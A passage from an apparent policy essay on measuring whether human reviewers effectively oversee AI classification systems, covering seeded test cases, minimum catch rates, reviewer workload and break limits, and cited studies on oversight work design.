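Airport officers see thousands of images a month, but a caseworker might handle only 20 files a day. If 3% of those files contained seeded errors, the caseworker would take about eight months to see 100 of them. A team of ten would see 100 in less than four weeks, but the result would apply only to the team as a whole. Most organisations can therefore test their review process quickly, but not their individual reviewers.

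A convincing test case is also harder to make than an image of a knife projected into a baggage scan. A caseworker may discover the test by phoning the claimant or recognising a family from last year. Reviewers who learn to spot the tests may take care over those and rush the rest, which would raise the measured catch rate while lowering the real one.

Tests take time from real cases. If a team reviews 1,000 cases a week with no capacity to spare, 30 tests will leave 30 real cases waiting. A hospital could suspend testing when urgent scans pile up, but it would then learn nothing about how radiologists perform under pressure.

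The share of test cases also affects the measured catch rate. If an auditor visits for a week and plants errors in half the cases, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors than they normally do, because of the prevalence effect. Planting errors at a low, steady rate gives a more accurate figure.

### Checklists or experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes two extremes between which a regulator can choose when checking whether oversight is effective. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the reviewer has received training, knows about over-trusting the system and has a stop button. At the other, reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers count the errors the reviewers detect and the outputs they correctly override.

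Checklists are inexpensive, but an organisation can meet every item on one while its reviewers catch nothing. Experiments measure what reviewers catch, but they require specialists, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiments after a software update or a change of staff. The paper suggests combining the two methods, for example by adding an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer.

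That order would let the worst cases through, because a nominal review with complete paperwork gives a clear answer. It would be better to require a test by default and use the checklist for what a test cannot show, such as whether the stop button works. Seeded cases make testing much cheaper because they use the organisation's own staff and queue. They also run continuously, so they show the effect of an update or new staff. Small companies may still struggle, so the provider could supply ready-made test cases with the system.

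A test with unfair outputs would still need an agreed standard of fairness. The paper also warns that an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one, so it makes sense to set the pass mark before testing.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the system alone. Seeded cases measure error detection, so passing a seeded test doesn't show that oversight meets the third and highest standard. Testing that requires comparing the results of people working with the AI against those of the AI alone and of unaided people, as Schlicker and colleagues proposed.

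### Time, breaks and the work itself

EU rules require airport officers to take a break of at least 10 minutes from X-ray images after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. The AI Act sets no similar limit for human reviewers. Twenty minutes may not suit someone reading welfare files, but a deployer can find a suitable limit by measuring how the share of seeded cases that reviewers catch changes with time since their last break.

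People checking exam grades at a similar pace found it frustrating. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses, concentrating on borderline grades or choosing answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. The first two approaches could catch more errors if the weaknesses are well understood, but the third would leave the hardest answers unchecked.

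The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI's reasoning, contribute something useful, and exchange views with other reviewers. Faas and colleagues connect these wishes to a model from work psychology, in which good work is stimulating, builds mastery, allows autonomy, involves other people and makes tolerable demands.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors read anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on at least five a week. Even at this modest volume, the tutors found the work repetitive and isolating, and they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

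Changes to the screen solved part of the problem. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to focus on, and a sharing feature connected them with one another. They still doubted, with good reason, whether the work mattered, because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Redesigning the screen cannot make up for an organisation's failure to act on what its reviewers find.

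Neither study measured whether happier reviewers catch more errors. Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, though the idea is plausible because a bored reviewer has less reason to look closely. A deployer should therefore also check a new screen against seeded results.

Reviewers who stop doing the task themselves may also lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. Evidence from real workplaces is limited. Faas and colleagues cite a year-long study in radiation oncology as one of the few to follow people over time, and it too reported damage to mastery. Airport officers search the whole image whether or not the software has marked it, so they keep practising, which may be why they found most of the bombs the software missed.

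Other reviewers can practise by handling some cases with the output hidden. This leads to more errors if the classifier helps. For example, if people are right 80% of the time alone and 90% with the classifier, hiding its output for a tenth of cases adds one error per 100 cases overall. Where an error could kill someone, reviewers should practise on closed cases instead.

### Requirements for testing and workload

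The provider should build seeded testing into the system, because only the provider can guarantee that a test looks like any other case. Before launch, the provider should show that no decision on a test case can trigger a payment, a letter or an arrest. The deployer should keep the share of tests steady and add new ones regularly. If reviewers do much better on old tests than on new ones, they have probably learned to recognise the old ones. An outsider should also occasionally submit a complete fictional case, much like covert testers at airports, to check the parts of the process that seeded tests bypass.

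*Minimum catch rate.* The break-even formula gives the lowest defensible figure. If the classifier is right on 95% of the cases people review, and reviewers wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs, they must catch more than 38% of its errors to improve accuracy. A deployer that relies on review to prevent serious harm should require more, say 70%, and the whole margin of error around the measured catch rate should lie above that figure. With 100 seeded errors, reviewers would have to catch at least 79. The deployer should also limit wrongful overrides, because reviewers could otherwise meet the minimum by objecting to every output.

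Both rates should meet the standard for every group of people the system classifies. When the catch rate is around 80%, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups takes about 256 seeded errors per group. If the team fails the test, the deployer should stop counting review as a safeguard until it passes a new one. A reviewer's low score on a few dozen cases justifies training but not a penalty.

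*Maximum caseload.* During the pilot, the provider should randomly assign reviewers to different speeds and test each speed with 100 seeded errors. If reviewers catch 82% at 20 cases an hour, 78% at 30 and 61% at 40, only the slowest speed clearly meets the 70% standard. The instructions for use, which bind the deployer, should then set the limit at 20 cases an hour.

The limit determines how many people the deployer needs. At 20 cases an hour, 900 flags a day take 45 hours to review. Adding 10 minutes' rest after every 20 minutes of work brings the total to 67.5 hours, or nine people working seven and a half hours each. A deployer that can afford only six reviewers should send fewer cases to review and estimate how many more errors will go unchecked, rather than ask the reviewers to work faster.
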